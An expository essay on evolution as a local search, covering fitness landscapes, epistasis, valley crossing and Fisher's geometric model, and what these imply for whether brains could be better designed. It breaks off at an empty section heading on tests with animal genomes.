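# Evolution as a Local Search and the Developmental Limits on Redesigning Brains

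## What it means to call evolution a local search

Evolution by natural selection changes organisms through small inherited alterations, which spread or disappear depending on how they affect survival and reproduction at the time. Computer scientists call a similar method local search. It starts with some solution to a problem, tries slightly altered versions, keeps any that does better, and stops when no small alteration helps. Local search often finds good solutions, but it can stop at one that is better than similar solutions and worse than some very different one. If evolution has the same weakness, some features of living things, perhaps including features of the human brain, are worse than they might have been.

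An organism's genotype is the set of gene variants it carries. A mutation is a change in that set, usually caused by an error in copying DNA. Offspring can inherit it if it occurs in the cells that make eggs or sperm. A genotype's fitness is its expected reproductive success relative to others in the same environment. Through selection, genotypes with higher fitness become more common over the generations. Higher fitness does not necessarily mean greater strength or intelligence, and a genotype that does well in one environment may do badly in another.

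### An example with two genes

Take an organism with two genes, each of which comes in two versions. The first is either a or A and the second is either b or B, which allows four genotypes. Suppose they have these fitnesses:

| Genotype | Fitness |
|---|---|
| ab | 1.0 |
| Ab | 0.9 |
| aB | 0.9 |
| AB | 1.2 |

Every member of the population starts as ab. Then a mutation turns one a into A, and the carrier, now Ab, leaves on average nine offspring for every ten that an ab organism leaves. If Ab makes up a share p of one generation, its share of the next is 0.9p/(1 − 0.1p), which is about 0.9p when Ab is rare. After ten generations about 35 percent of the original share remains, and after twenty about 12 percent. A mutation from b to B spreads no better. So the population stays at ab, although AB would be 20 percent fitter. Genotype ab is a local peak, fitter than every genotype one mutation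 away, and AB is the global peak, the fittest genotype of all.

Ab dies out at exactly the same rate whether the fitness of AB is 1.2 or 12. To say that selection cannot plan ahead means only that a mutation spreads or fails according to its present effect, regardless of what it might later make possible.

If each mutation occurs in one birth in 100 million, both occur together in one birth in 10 million billion. AB is nearly twenty times more likely to arise in two steps, with the second mutation occurring in a descendant of an Ab or aB organism before that line dies out. Even so, the first AB organism would take more than 500 million generations to appear in a population of a million. In a population of a trillion bacteria, it would take a few hundred generations, but animals with large brains have far smaller populations than that.

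Sex is of limited help. An Ab parent and an aB parent can have an AB child, but while AB is rare, its carriers mate almost entirely with ab partners, and the shuffling of genes can separate A from B again. In a simple model where each organism has one copy of each gene, if shuffling separates the two genes half the time, AB multiplies by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 per generation and disappears. AB spreads only if the genes separate less than one time in six.

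The trap depends on epistasis, in which a mutation's effect varies with the other mutations present. Here A lowers fitness when paired with b and raises it when paired with B. If A and B each lowered fitness by 0.1 regardless of the other, AB would have a fitness of 0.8 and would not be a better design than ab. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that, leaving aside mutations with no effect, more than one peak can exist only where some pair of mutations reverses each other's effects in this way. Such a pair does not guarantee a second peak, because mutations in other genes may provide a route that avoids the drop in fitness.

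### Wright's landscape

The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the standard picture of this predicament in 1932, in a paper for the Sixth International Congress of Genetics. According to Gavrilets in *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*, he wanted to give a nontechnical explanation of the mathematics he had published the year before. Pigliucci (2008) traces the argument in *Sewall Wright’s adaptive landscapes*. Geneticists in Wright's time knew of about 400 mutations in the fruit fly and guessed that higher organisms had 1,000 genes or more. Even those numbers allowed more combinations than there are particles in the universe, so any species occupies a tiny part of what is possible. Wright drew a small example with 32 genotypes, each one step from five others, and proposed another dimension for fitness.

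The result is a fitness landscape, which maps each possible genotype to its fitness and treats genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. Wright estimated that an accurate landscape would need about 9,000 dimensions. He drew a hilly contour map instead, and wrote that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", while higher peaks might lie beyond valleys. In the two-gene example, Ab and aB are the valley. Biologists now call the climb an adaptive walk, a series of single mutations that each raise fitness. Srivastava and colleagues note that this describes populations in which selection is strong and mutation is rare.

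Wright's own explanation of how a population could cross the valley relied on genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that occurs when some organisms happen to leave more offspring than others. By the standard formula, a single Ab mutant has roughly a 3 percent chance of taking over by luck in a population of ten, but only about a one in two billion chance in a population of a hundred. Wright therefore imagined a species divided into many small groups, one of which might cross a valley by chance and then spread its genes to the rest by migration. Pigliucci reports that more than seventy years later, biologists had still not settled how likely this is.

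Pigliucci also thinks the landscape picture has misled people. Genotypes cannot be arranged on a flat surface so that each is next to all its neighbours. In thousands of dimensions, a population may find a way around a valley that looks impassable on paper, and models with many genes can test this. He also asks why a species should need to reach higher peaks at all, since selection may just remove what fails and leave what is good enough. This seems right, but it mainly changes what biologists count as a problem, and the species still lacks the better design.

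### Evolution as tinkering

The biologist Jacob (1977) put the same idea without mathematics in *Evolution and Tinkering*. He thought natural selection was more like a tinkerer than an engineer, to which people often compared it. An engineer works from a plan, with materials and machines made for the job, and a good one gets close to the best that the technology of the day allows. A tinkerer has no definite product in mind and makes something workable out of whatever is available, such as a roulette wheel from an old bicycle wheel.

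Jacob's best biological example is the lung. Following the biologist Ernst Mayr, he described how certain freshwater fish in stagnant pools began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the oesophagus. Any enlargement of that wall brought in more oxygen, so pouches formed and grew into lungs. Evolution could take this route because every stage helped the fish get oxygen. Jacob also mentioned the vertebrate retina, whose light receptors point away from the light.

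The tinkerer analogy overstates evolution's freedom, because a tinkerer can leave a machine in pieces overnight, but a lineage has to produce animals that can survive and reproduce in every generation.

Jacob ended with the human brain, which he likened to a jet engine fitted to an old horse cart, with a new cortex for thinking laid over an old structure for emotion. He took this layered account from the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, and neuroanatomists have since abandoned it. The passage is part of the history of the idea and is not evidence that the brain is badly built.

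### Four reasons for a missing improvement

When an animal lacks a feature that looks like an improvement, a local peak is only one possible explanation. Evolution may have no reachable path to the better design, a trade-off may cancel the gain, a physical limit may rule the design out, or selection may not favor it.

A path can be missing because the intermediate steps lower fitness, as in the two-gene case, or because the necessary variation never arises. Macmillan's *Evolution Is Constrained by History and Trade-Offs*, a textbook chapter, explains that a trait cannot evolve if the gene variant for it does not exist, however useful it would be. The way an embryo builds its body can also bias or limit which variants arise, which is called a developmental constraint. In an experiment described in Gilbert's *Developmental Constraints* (2000), researchers treated the limb buds of axolotls,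 a kind of salamander, with colchicine, a drug that stops cells dividing. The limbs that grew were smaller and had lost particular digits in a particular order. They looked much like the normal limbs of other salamanders whose limb buds are small.

Gilbert's other example directly concerns the nervous system. The notochord is a rod of tissue that is only a vestige in adult vertebrates, but a lineage cannot simply drop it, because the embryo needs it to mark out the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Cao, Garai and colleagues (2024), in *The logic of monsters*, would attribute this to selection, since embryos with defective notochord signals do form and then die, probably in any environment. They distinguish such cases from variants that development never produces. Both leave the lineage without a path, but the second kind is harder to establish, because researchers cannot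 count embryos that never form, as they can dead ones, or observe an animal whose variation owes nothing to development and use it as a baseline.

The most direct evidence that evolution could not reach a design would come from building it. If researchers make AB in the laboratory and it outgrows ab, while Ab and aB lag behind, then a valley separates ab from AB. Nobody can yet do this for a whole organ, so biologists look for another lineage that started from a different place and arrived at the better version. Breeding experiments can provide evidence against an unreachable design. Barton (2024), in *Limits to species' range*, writes that heritable variation is abundant and that selection quickly moves all but the smallest populations beyond their original range of traits. It is therefore hard to attribute an organ's size to a lack of variation. Breeding experiments are weaker evidence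 about a new arrangement of parts because, as Cao and colleagues point out, success in breeding for many traits does not show that variation is equally likely in every direction.

In a trade-off, improving one trait necessarily worsens another that also matters for fitness. *Biological constraint, evolutionary spandrels and antagonistic pleiotropy* (2024) gives the example of male guppies, whose bright patches attract both females and predators. Researchers can detect a trade-off by selecting for one trait and measuring the other. Fraebel, Mickalide and colleagues (2017), in *Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space*, selected the bacterium *E. coli* for faster spread through a porous material, which depends on both swimming and growth. The bacteria evolved to swim faster but grow more slowly in a rich medium, and did the reverse in a poor one. This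 is good evidence of a trade-off in *E. coli* as it is now built, though a differently built microbe might escape it.

A physical limit is a bound set by physics or computation that holds for any design of a given kind, however it arose. Whether a limit holds can depend on which kind is meant. According to Gilbert, no vertebrate has wheels because blood cannot circulate to a rotating organ. That may rule out wheels for any animal whose limbs need a blood supply, but it does not rule them out for bicycles. Establishing a limit requires both a calculation from physics and the failure of all designs, natural and artificial, to exceed it, so a single design that exceeds it refutes the claim.

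Finally, the improvement may bring no reproductive advantage, or one so slight that chance outweighs it in a small population. A talent for algebra, for example, would probably have done very little to help a prehistoric forager leave more descendants. The sign of this is that the trait varies harmlessly, but animals with more of it don't leave more descendants. In practice, this is easy to confuse with a trade-off, because a small disadvantage can go unnoticed.

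### The parts of a brain

A brain consists largely of neurons, which carry electrical signals, and other cells that support them. A typical neuron receives signals on short branches and sends its own along a single fibre, the axon, which can be less than a millimetre or more than a metre long. Signals pass to the next cell at a junction called a synapse, usually through chemicals. Grey matter holds the cell bodies and most of the local connections. White matter consists mostly of long-distance axons. Its colour comes from myelin, a fatty sheath around some of these axons that speeds their signals.

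All four reasons could bear on why axons are slow. The fastest axons carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, while a copper cable carries them at a large fraction of the speed of light. Perhaps no series of useful small steps leads from membranes and salty fluid to metal wire. Thicker axons would be faster, but they take up room that other cells could use. An animal whose muscles need tens of milliseconds to contract may also have had little to gain from much quicker nerves. The speed of light is a physical limit, but even the fastest axons are millions of times slower.

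The same question arises for the brain as a whole. If human brains are stuck at a local peak, better minds are possible, and people who can choose a design might build one that no series of mutations would reach. If brains are at a physical limit, perhaps nobody can build a better one with any materials. Trade-offs are harder to interpret, because a drawback that matters to an animal with a body to feed may not matter to a machine. If selection never favoured more intelligence than people have, improving on it might be fairly easy. There is no reason to expect the same answer for every feature of the brain.

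## Mathematical models of climbing on rugged fitness landscapes

The two-gene example shows that a population can get stuck, but not how likely this is in an organism with thousands of genes. Nobody can measure the fitness of every combination of so many genes, so theorists invent landscapes by choosing a rule that gives each genotype a fitness. They then work out how many peaks the landscape has, how high they are and where adaptive walks end, all of which depend heavily on the rule.

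### When mutations reverse each other's effects

A mutation shows sign epistasis if it raises fitness in some genotypes and lowers it in others. In reciprocal sign epistasis, each of two mutations determines whether the other raises or lowers fitness, as A and B did in the earlier example. If aB had a fitness of 1.1 rather than 0.9, B would raise fitness with or without A. Only A would then show sign epistasis, and the population could climb from ab to aB to AB.

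Srivastava and colleagues report a proof that a landscape with n peaks must contain at least n − 1 cases of reciprocal sign epistasis. Even where two genes interact in this way, a third can provide an uphill route around the obstacle. For example, if genotypes that carry c keep their original fitnesses, and abC, AbC and ABC have fitnesses of 1.05, 1.10 and 1.15, a population at abc can gain C, then A, then B, and finally lose C to reach ABc, with a fitness of 1.2. This takes four mutations instead of two, but each raises fitness. With very many genes, a landscape can have a single peak even though almost every pair of genes shows reciprocal sign epistasis. Finding one such pair therefore does not show that a population is trapped.

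### Three models

The House of Cards model gives every genotype a random fitness, independent of its neighbours' fitnesses. With L genes of two states each, a genotype has L neighbours. It is a peak if it is fitter than all of them, which has probability 1/(L + 1) because each of the L + 1 genotypes is equally likely to be the fittest. There are 2^L genotypes, so the average number of peaks is 2^L/(L + 1). This is about 93 peaks for 10 genes and about 49,900 for 20.

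How much fitness a population loses by stopping at one of these peaks depends on how the random fitnesses are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average peak in the 20-gene case has a fitness of about 0.95 and the global peak is very close to 1, so a population stuck on an average peak loses little. If they follow a bell curve, the average peak is about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean and the global peak about 4.9.

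Few biologists think real mutations scramble fitness so completely. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, and his colleagues introduced a model in the 1980s in which the amount of scrambling can vary. It has N genes, and each makes a contribution to fitness that depends on its own state and on the states of K other genes. As *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* sets it out, fitness is the average of these contributions:

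F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)/N

If K is 2, each gene's contribution depends on three two-state genes, so the theorist draws eight random numbers for it, one for each combination. A mutation alters three contributions on average and leaves the rest unchanged, so neighbouring genotypes have similar fitness. If K is 0, the genes act independently and there is one peak. If K is N − 1, every mutation alters every contribution, and the result is the House of Cards model.

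In *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens*, a simulated NK landscape with 10 genes, each interacting with K = 2 others, had 8 peaks, far fewer than the 93 expected on a fully random landscape of that size. For real molecules, *How far can you go?* cites estimates of K below 1 for short strands that bind a protein and between 1 and 3 for protein folding, but nobody has a comparable estimate for an organ.

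A landscape with fewer peaks is not always easier to climb. On NK landscapes with small K, the chance that any uphill path connects two distant genotypes falls towards zero as the number of genes grows. Because each gene interacts with so few others, some pairs of mutations reverse each other's effects regardless of the rest of the genotype, so changing a third gene cannot open a way round them. A long path would have to get past many such pairs. House of Cards landscapes have far more peaks, yet when each gene has four variants, about 53 percent of all genotypes have an uphill path to an average peak. A population may still take a different path and end at another peak.

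The Rough Mount Fuji model adds a general slope. The theorist picks a reference genotype and sets

fitness = −c × d + random part

where d is the number of mutations separating a genotype from the reference and c is the steepness of the slope. The peaks are easy to count if the random part follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. If each step towards the reference is worth about one and a half standard deviations of the random part, there are on average 30 peaks with 10 genes and about 14,500 with 20. Despite all these peaks, in large landscapes even a gentle slope makes it very likely that an uphill path leads to the reference genotype.

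Srivastava and colleagues conclude in a review that counting peaks is a poor way to judge navigability, or how easily a population can climb a landscape. Biologists have no agreed measure of navigability. The researchers propose running many adaptive walks, dividing the average fitness of the peaks where the walks end by the fitness of the global peak, and subtracting the result from 1. A score of 0 means that every walk reaches the global peak. In simulations with four genes of four variants each, the number of peaks correlated only weakly with this score on most kinds of landscape, and Rough Mount Fuji landscapes had much lower scores than the other two models. Calculating the score requires knowing the whole landscape first.

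### Climbs too long to finish

Wright assumed that selection would carry a species to the nearest peak fairly soon. The computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev questioned this in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013). He proved that on NK landscapes with K of 2 or more, finding any peak, even a low one, is as hard as the hardest problems in a class called polynomial local search. In these problems, it is easy to score a candidate and to check whether any small change improves it. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method solves the hardest of them in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

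Kaznatcheev's proof uses a puzzle called Weighted 2SAT. The puzzle has a row of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 7 is off". Each condition is worth a number of points. The player flips one switch at a time and looks for a setting that no single flip improves. Kaznatcheev showed how to convert any such puzzle into a landscape with one gene for each switch and one for each condition. A condition's gene contributes the points when the two switches satisfy the condition, and one extra point when the gene itself is in state 1. Its contribution depends on two other genes, so K is 2. At every peak, all the condition genes are in state 1, and the switch genes give a setting of the puzzle that no single flip improves. Earlier work had shown that the puzzle is among the hardest problems in the class.

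If the common belief is right, there are NK landscapes on which no evolutionary process finds a peak quickly, even one with sex and drift. Whether or not it is right, some NK landscapes have genotypes from which every uphill path to a peak takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of genes and c is a positive constant.

Long climbs can occur even on a landscape with a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. If such a landscape has n genes, a path of at most n steps leads to the peak from every genotype. Kaznatcheev adapted a theorem showing that on some of these landscapes, a population that picks at random among its uphill mutations will almost certainly take at least e^(c·n^(1/3)) steps. The theorem does not specify the constant c, but if c were 1, the minimum would be about 22,000 steps for 1,000 genes and 10 trillion for 27,000. In a later paper, *Computational complexity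 is an ultimate constraint on evolution*, Kaznatcheev calls landscapes hard if reaching a peak takes an infeasible time. In one of his examples, a population with 120 genes that had taken a step every second since the Big Bang would still not have reached a peak.

Mathematicians have looked for the simplest gene interactions that can make uphill climbs exponentially long. Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019) showed in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* that a climb takes at most n(n + 1)/2 steps for n two-state genes, or 210 steps for 20 genes, if the genes interact only in pairs and the network of interactions has no loops. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) showed in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* that only modestly more complex networks can make climbs exponentially long. They built a chain of eight-gene modules in which the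 length of every uphill path from one particular starting genotype grows exponentially with the number of modules.

The number of steps a population takes to reach a fitness peak can also depend on which uphill mutations it follows. In *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024) studied landscapes where the genes have an order and the best state of each depends only on genes before it. Random uphill steps reach the peak quickly on these landscapes, but always taking the largest gain can require exponentially many steps.

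These are worst cases, and Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from them, since nobody knows whether such landscapes are common or exist at all. The proofs also don't account for the size of each fitness gain. In a population of 10,000, chance generally outweighs an advantage smaller than about one part in 10,000. If the peak is ten times as fit as the starting genotype and every step must gain at least that much, a climb can have at most about 23,000 steps. A longer climb would need some steps too small for selection to favor reliably, so climbs that outlast the universe are probably irrelevant to animals. But at one step every thousand generations, 23,000 steps would still take a large animal hundreds of millions of years.

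An improvement may also be missing because the population is still climbing. Kaznatcheev points to *E. coli*, which kept gaining fitness for more than 50,000 generations in a constant laboratory environment, though he grants that the bacteria may have been crossing small valleys from one peak to the next. If a lineage is still climbing, useful mutations are available now and ordinary selection can improve a brain feature, but if the lineage is stuck, selection will not improve the feature however long it continues.

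### Ways past a valley

A population at a local peak can sometimes leave it. A small population may do so by drift, as Wright proposed. In a larger one, a harmful first mutation almost never takes over, but one of its few carriers may still produce offspring with a second mutation that makes the combination beneficial. Biologists call this process stochastic tunnelling.

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, derived the rate of tunnelling, which is easy to follow step by step. In a population of N organisms with mutation rate μ, about Nμ single mutants appear in each generation. If they have a disadvantage δ, each founds a line that comprises about 1/δ organisms in total before it dies out. Each of these has a chance μ of the second mutation, and a double mutant with advantage s escapes early extinction by bad luck with a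 probability of about s. Multiplying these together gives

crossing rate ≈ Nμ²s/δ per generation

leaving out a factor of a few. In the two-gene example δ is 0.1 and s is 0.2. With a population of a million and a mutation rate of one in 100 million, the formula gives one crossing in 5 billion generations, or a little over a billion with the missing factors restored. For an animal with a generation of 25 years, that is longer than the age of the universe.

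A shallow valley is much easier to cross. If the intermediates are neutral, the rate becomes roughly N√(μ³s), and the same population crosses in about two million generations. A wider valley is much harder, since each additional harmful intermediate multiplies the rate by about μ/δ, which is one in 10 million here. These figures are for a single valley, however. If a genome had a million valleys as deep as the one in the example, each with something better on the other side, the population would cross one every few thousand generations. Tunnelling therefore weakens the claim that populations stop improving altogether much more than the claim that they miss some specific better design.

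Other beneficial mutations can also prevent a population from crossing a valley. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled a race between a valley crossing and an uphill mutation that rules it out. If the uphill mutation in our example gives an advantage of 5 percent and occurs equally often, the double mutant gets started first only about four times in 10 million. Ochs and Desai found that intermediate-sized populations are the most likely to acquire the uphill mutation. Smaller ones drift across valleys more often, and larger ones produce more double mutants.

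Their formula predicts that tunnelling overtakes drift at a population of about 80 in the two-gene example, which helps explain why Wright wanted small groups. If a species of a million lived in 100,000 groups of ten, one group would cross the valley in roughly 200,000 generations, compared with more than a billion for a single mixed population. But the groups would have to stay isolated and survive that long, while other harmful mutations also took over in them by chance. Drift is therefore a plausible way across a valley only if the valley is shallow.

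Sex brings mutations from different parents together and also separates them. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that shuffling helps most when the chance of separating the two genes is about half of s, the double mutant's advantage. In one of their cases, with 100 million organisms and a disadvantage of 0.005 percent for single mutants, this made the crossing about 20 times faster than without sex, while frequent shuffling made it about 200 times slower. When shuffling is frequent and the intermediates are clearly harmful, the waiting time grows roughly as e^(Nδ²/s). For a population (N) of a million, with a single-mutant disadvantage (δ) of 0.01 and s of 0.2, the exponent is 500, so the population will effectively never cross. Genes on different chromosomes separate half the time, so shuffling is frequent for most pairs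 of animal genes. Sex therefore often makes a peak harder to leave, even though it speeds up the climb by combining helpful mutations.

Some apparent peaks are plateaus. Many genotypes can produce the same trait, and those connected by mutations that don't change the trait form a neutral network. A population can drift along this network without losing fitness until it reaches a genotype with a better neighbour. If fitness is random and a network borders ε different traits, the chance that none of them is better is 1/(ε + 1). A network that borders 1,000 traits is a dead end about one time in a thousand, whereas a genotype in the 20-gene House of Cards is a dead end about one time in 21. Neutral networks are probably the strongest objection to Wright's picture at the level of molecules such as RNA. They can also delay a population. Srivastava and colleagues report that in a simulation of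 simple branching body shapes called Biomorphs, 32 percent of walks were still wandering on a plateau after a million steps, and the other 68 percent had stopped at a local peak.

A change in the environment can turn a valley into a slope. If Ab is fitter than ab during a long drought, the population may move to Ab and then reach AB, where it may stay after the rain returns. In simulations on Rough Mount Fuji landscapes that varied over time, the changes helped populations with sex escape from local peaks. But environmental change can move a population away from a good design as easily as towards one.

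Finally, a landscape with more genes, or more variants of each gene, has more ways around a valley, like the detour through C. This is a good reason to doubt traps found by studying only a few genes. But many of the extra routes do not lead to the highest peak. In Rough Mount Fuji simulations, adding variants per gene increased the number of uphill paths to the global peak but lowered the probability of reaching it. Mutations that duplicate whole genes enlarge the landscape, and theorists have hardly begun to model this.

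### What the models leave out

These models map genotype directly to fitness, without representing the brain or its development. A real brain develops through interactions among thousands of genes, other tissues and the animal's own activity, and its value to the animal also depends on the animal's body, its food supply and the other animals around it. The models can show that an evolutionary trap is possible, or that a way around it is possible. But House of Cards and Rough Mount Fuji assumptions lead to different estimates of how often evolution gets stuck, and no measurement of brains can yet settle which is closer to reality.

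To apply the theory to a particular feature, such as the direction the retina's receptors point, a biologist would need to know which mutations alter it, what the intermediate eyes would look like, and how well animals with those eyes would survive. Whether a genotype is a peak also depends on which mutations the theorist includes, because a peak under single-letter changes in DNA may not be one if gene duplications are also possible. Even if we proved that the human brain is at a local peak, we would not know how much better the next peak is. The gap could be as small as in the House of Cards model with evenly spread fitness values, or much larger.

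## Fisher's geometric model and the cost of large mutations

The models in the previous section give each genotype a fitness without describing the organism. In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher left out the genes and described an organism only by its traits, such as the length of a bone or the curvature of a lens. His model has one best combination of traits, so it has none of Wright's separate hills. In this model, a large random change to an organism with many traits is very unlikely to be an improvement, even if the organism is far from the best design. Fisher described the model in no more than a page, and biologists seldom used it until the 1990s, according to *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014).

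### A random step in many dimensions

Fisher's model represents an organism as a point in a space with one axis for each of n independent traits that affect fitness. The best combination of traits for the environment is another point, the optimum, at a distance z from the organism. Fitness falls with this distance at the same rate in every direction. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction. A random direction almost always has some component along every axis, so almost every mutation changes every trait at least slightly. Biologists call the influence of one gene or mutation on several traits pleiotropy, and this extreme form universal pleiotropy.

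With one trait, a small mutation moves the organism either towards the optimum or away from it, so half of them help. With two traits, a mutation helps if it lands inside the circle that is centred on the optimum and passes through the organism. Because the circle curves, slightly less than half of small steps from the organism end inside it. If the mutation's size, r, is a tenth of the distance to the optimum, z, the chance is about 48 percent.

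The same reasoning works for any number of traits. Let θ be the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum. By the law of cosines, the square of the new distance is z² − 2zr cos θ + r². This is less than z² only if cos θ is greater than r/(2z), so a larger mutation has to point more directly at the optimum.

In a space with many dimensions, few random steps point accurately at anything. For a step of length 1, cos θ is the part of the step that lies along one particular axis. The squares of all n such parts add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n and a typical part is about 1/√n. When n is large, cos θ follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Multiplying by √n turns this into the standard bell curve, and a mutation helps if its value on that curve exceeds r√n/2z. Therefore

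chance of improvement ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n/2z)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of the standard bell curve that lies below x. In simulations described in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021), a set of reading-group notes, the bell curve was a very good approximation from about 10 traits upwards. The formula gives these chances:

| Mutation size (r/z) | 10 traits | 100 traits | 1,000 traits |
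|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 48% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 31% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 0.6% | less than one in 100 trillion |

The chances fall because most of a random step is at right angles to the direction of the optimum. With 1,000 traits and r at a tenth of z, a typical mutation moves the organism about 0.003z along the line to the optimum, either forwards or backwards. The sideways movement adds about 0.005z to the distance, more than a typical forward step gains.

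Large sideways effects can also recreate the two-gene trap. Suppose z is 1, and mutation A moves one trait 0.1 closer to its best value but moves another 0.5 away from its best value. The new distance is about 1.03, so A is harmful. Mutation B also moves the first trait 0.1 closer, but it moves the second 0.5 in the opposite direction, so it is equally harmful. Together, their side effects cancel and the distance falls to 0.8. So there can be several fitness peaks among genotypes even when there is only one best design. But a mutation in the same direction as A and a tenth the size would reduce the distance to 0.991, so the population is stuck only if no mutation that small is available.

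### Why the smallest mutations contribute little

Fisher concluded that adaptation consists of many tiny changes. In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that Fisher had neglected chance. Even a helpful mutation usually dies out by bad luck while it is rare, as in the valley crossings described earlier. If its advantage is s, its chance of spreading through a large population is only about 2s, so a mutation with an advantage of 0.1 percent disappears about 998 times in 1,000.

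Large improvements are rarer than small ones, but each is more likely to survive. With 100 traits, a mutation whose size is 1 percent of the distance to the optimum helps 48 percent of the time, and one whose size is 12 percent of that distance helps 27 percent of the time. The larger mutation is still about five times more likely to spread. If mutations of all sizes were equally common, those of about 12 percent would spread most often. With 1,000 traits, the size that spreads most often would be about 4 percent.

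Kimura considered one step at a time. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, simulated the whole series of steps by which organisms with 25 traits approached the optimum. The mutations that spread had roughly exponentially distributed sizes, with a few large and many small, and they tended to get smaller as the population neared the optimum. These results held under many assumptions about the supply of mutations, provided that small mutations were more common than large ones and the average mutation was small compared with the starting distance from the optimum.

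Real genetic differences often have this pattern. Orr cites work showing that as few as five regions of the genome account for the main differences in form between maize and its wild ancestor, teosinte. One gene seems to explain a difference in how the plants branch. Farmers may have selected maize more harshly than happens in nature, but two wild species of monkeyflower also differ in their flowers largely because of a few genes with large effects. Evolution can therefore take fairly large steps, especially when an organism is poorly adapted, but none of these plants reorganised its body in a single mutation.

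### The cost of complexity

In 2000 Orr combined Fisher's geometry with the chance that a beneficial mutation is lost to calculate how quickly a population adapts. He found that organisms with more traits adapt more slowly, which he called the cost of complexity. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) summarises his result as a rate of adaptation that falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits.

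Having more traits slows adaptation in three ways, and their effects multiply. If an organism with 10 traits and one with 100 are equally far from the optimum, and every mutation is a tenth as long as that distance, improvements are 1.4 times rarer in the organism with 100 traits. A typical improvement also moves it less far toward the optimum, so the advantage is smaller and the mutation is 3.7 times less likely to survive. The mutations that do spread move the population 3.5 times less far on average. Together, these effects make adaptation about 18 times slower. With 1,000 traits, it is about 2,000 times slower than with 10.

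This limits how fast a lineage adapts, since in Fisher's model some small mutations always help. It is another reason a lineage may still be climbing toward a fitness peak.

### Mutations that change only some traits

Universal pleiotropy is the weakest assumption in the argument. Günter Wagner, Jianzhi Zhang and their colleagues have argued that pleiotropy is usually modular, meaning that a mutation mainly affects one group of related traits. Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues (2025) report evidence for this view in *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits*. In a comparison of yeast, nematode worms and mice, most mutations affected a modest number of traits, and the links between genes and traits fell into clusters.

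How much modularity helps depends on which traits are far from their optimum. Suppose an organism has 1,000 traits and a mutation affects only 10 of them. If those 10 account for the whole distance to the optimum, a mutation a tenth as long as that distance has a 44 percent chance of helping, compared with 6 percent under universal pleiotropy. But if the distance is spread evenly over all 1,000 traits, the 10 traits are already close to their best values, so a mutation of the same length would usually overshoot, and its chance of helping is again about 6 percent. Modularity therefore helps most when the poorly adapted traits belong to the same module, such as the brain of an animal whose body already suits its way of life.

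Modularity can itself evolve. Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011), in *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, evolved small simulated networks, comparable to sets of genes that regulate one another, to produce a required response to an input. When the required response was more complicated, each mutation came to affect fewer traits, which helped the networks match the response more closely. However, the networks also lost more fitness to harmful mutations, because selection had more independent traits to maintain.

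A mutation's side effects can also change in real organisms. In *Most Pleiotropic Effects of Gene Knockouts Are Evolutionarily Transient in Yeasts*, researchers disabled 100 regulatory genes in each of two yeast strains. About 85 percent of the resulting changes in other genes' activity appeared in only one strain. The shared effects tended to involve the disabled gene's normal function. A side effect that blocks an improvement today might therefore disappear after changes elsewhere in the genome.

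The number of traits that matter also depends on the environment. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov (2020), in *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*, measured the fitness of hundreds of yeast mutants adapted to a shortage of glucose. A few inferred traits predicted the mutants' fitness under similar conditions, but traits that hardly mattered there could matter a lot in very different ones. *Low-dimensional genotype-fitness mapping across divergent environments suggests a limiting functions model* gives two possible explanations for why so few traits mattered. Selection may have kept only mutants with few important side effects in their home environment, or each environment may make only a few of a mutation's many effects important. In either case, counting all measurable traits would greatly overestimate n.

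Some highly pleiotropic mutations are useful because their effects all help. The review *Toward a Functional Genetics of Adaptation* describes yeast that had to both ferment glucose and respire the resulting ethanol. Of the first beneficial mutations, 85 percent improved both processes, compared with 35 percent of the second. The decline fits Fisher's model, in which broad changes are less likely to help near the optimum. The initial 85 percent is harder to explain if mutations point in random directions, but a mutation in a gene that controls both processes could improve them together.

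Fisher's model also has a fixed optimum, while real environments change. In *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014) used calculations and simulations of 1,000 individuals to study a population trailing behind a steadily moving optimum. Most of the mutations that spread were of intermediate size, and organisms with more traits took larger steps. They assumed that adding traits does not reduce a mutation's effect on each one, so the total size of a typical mutation grows with the number of traits, which favours the finding of larger steps. Mutations that helped the population keep up also often pushed other traits away from their best values.

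### Tests on animal genomes

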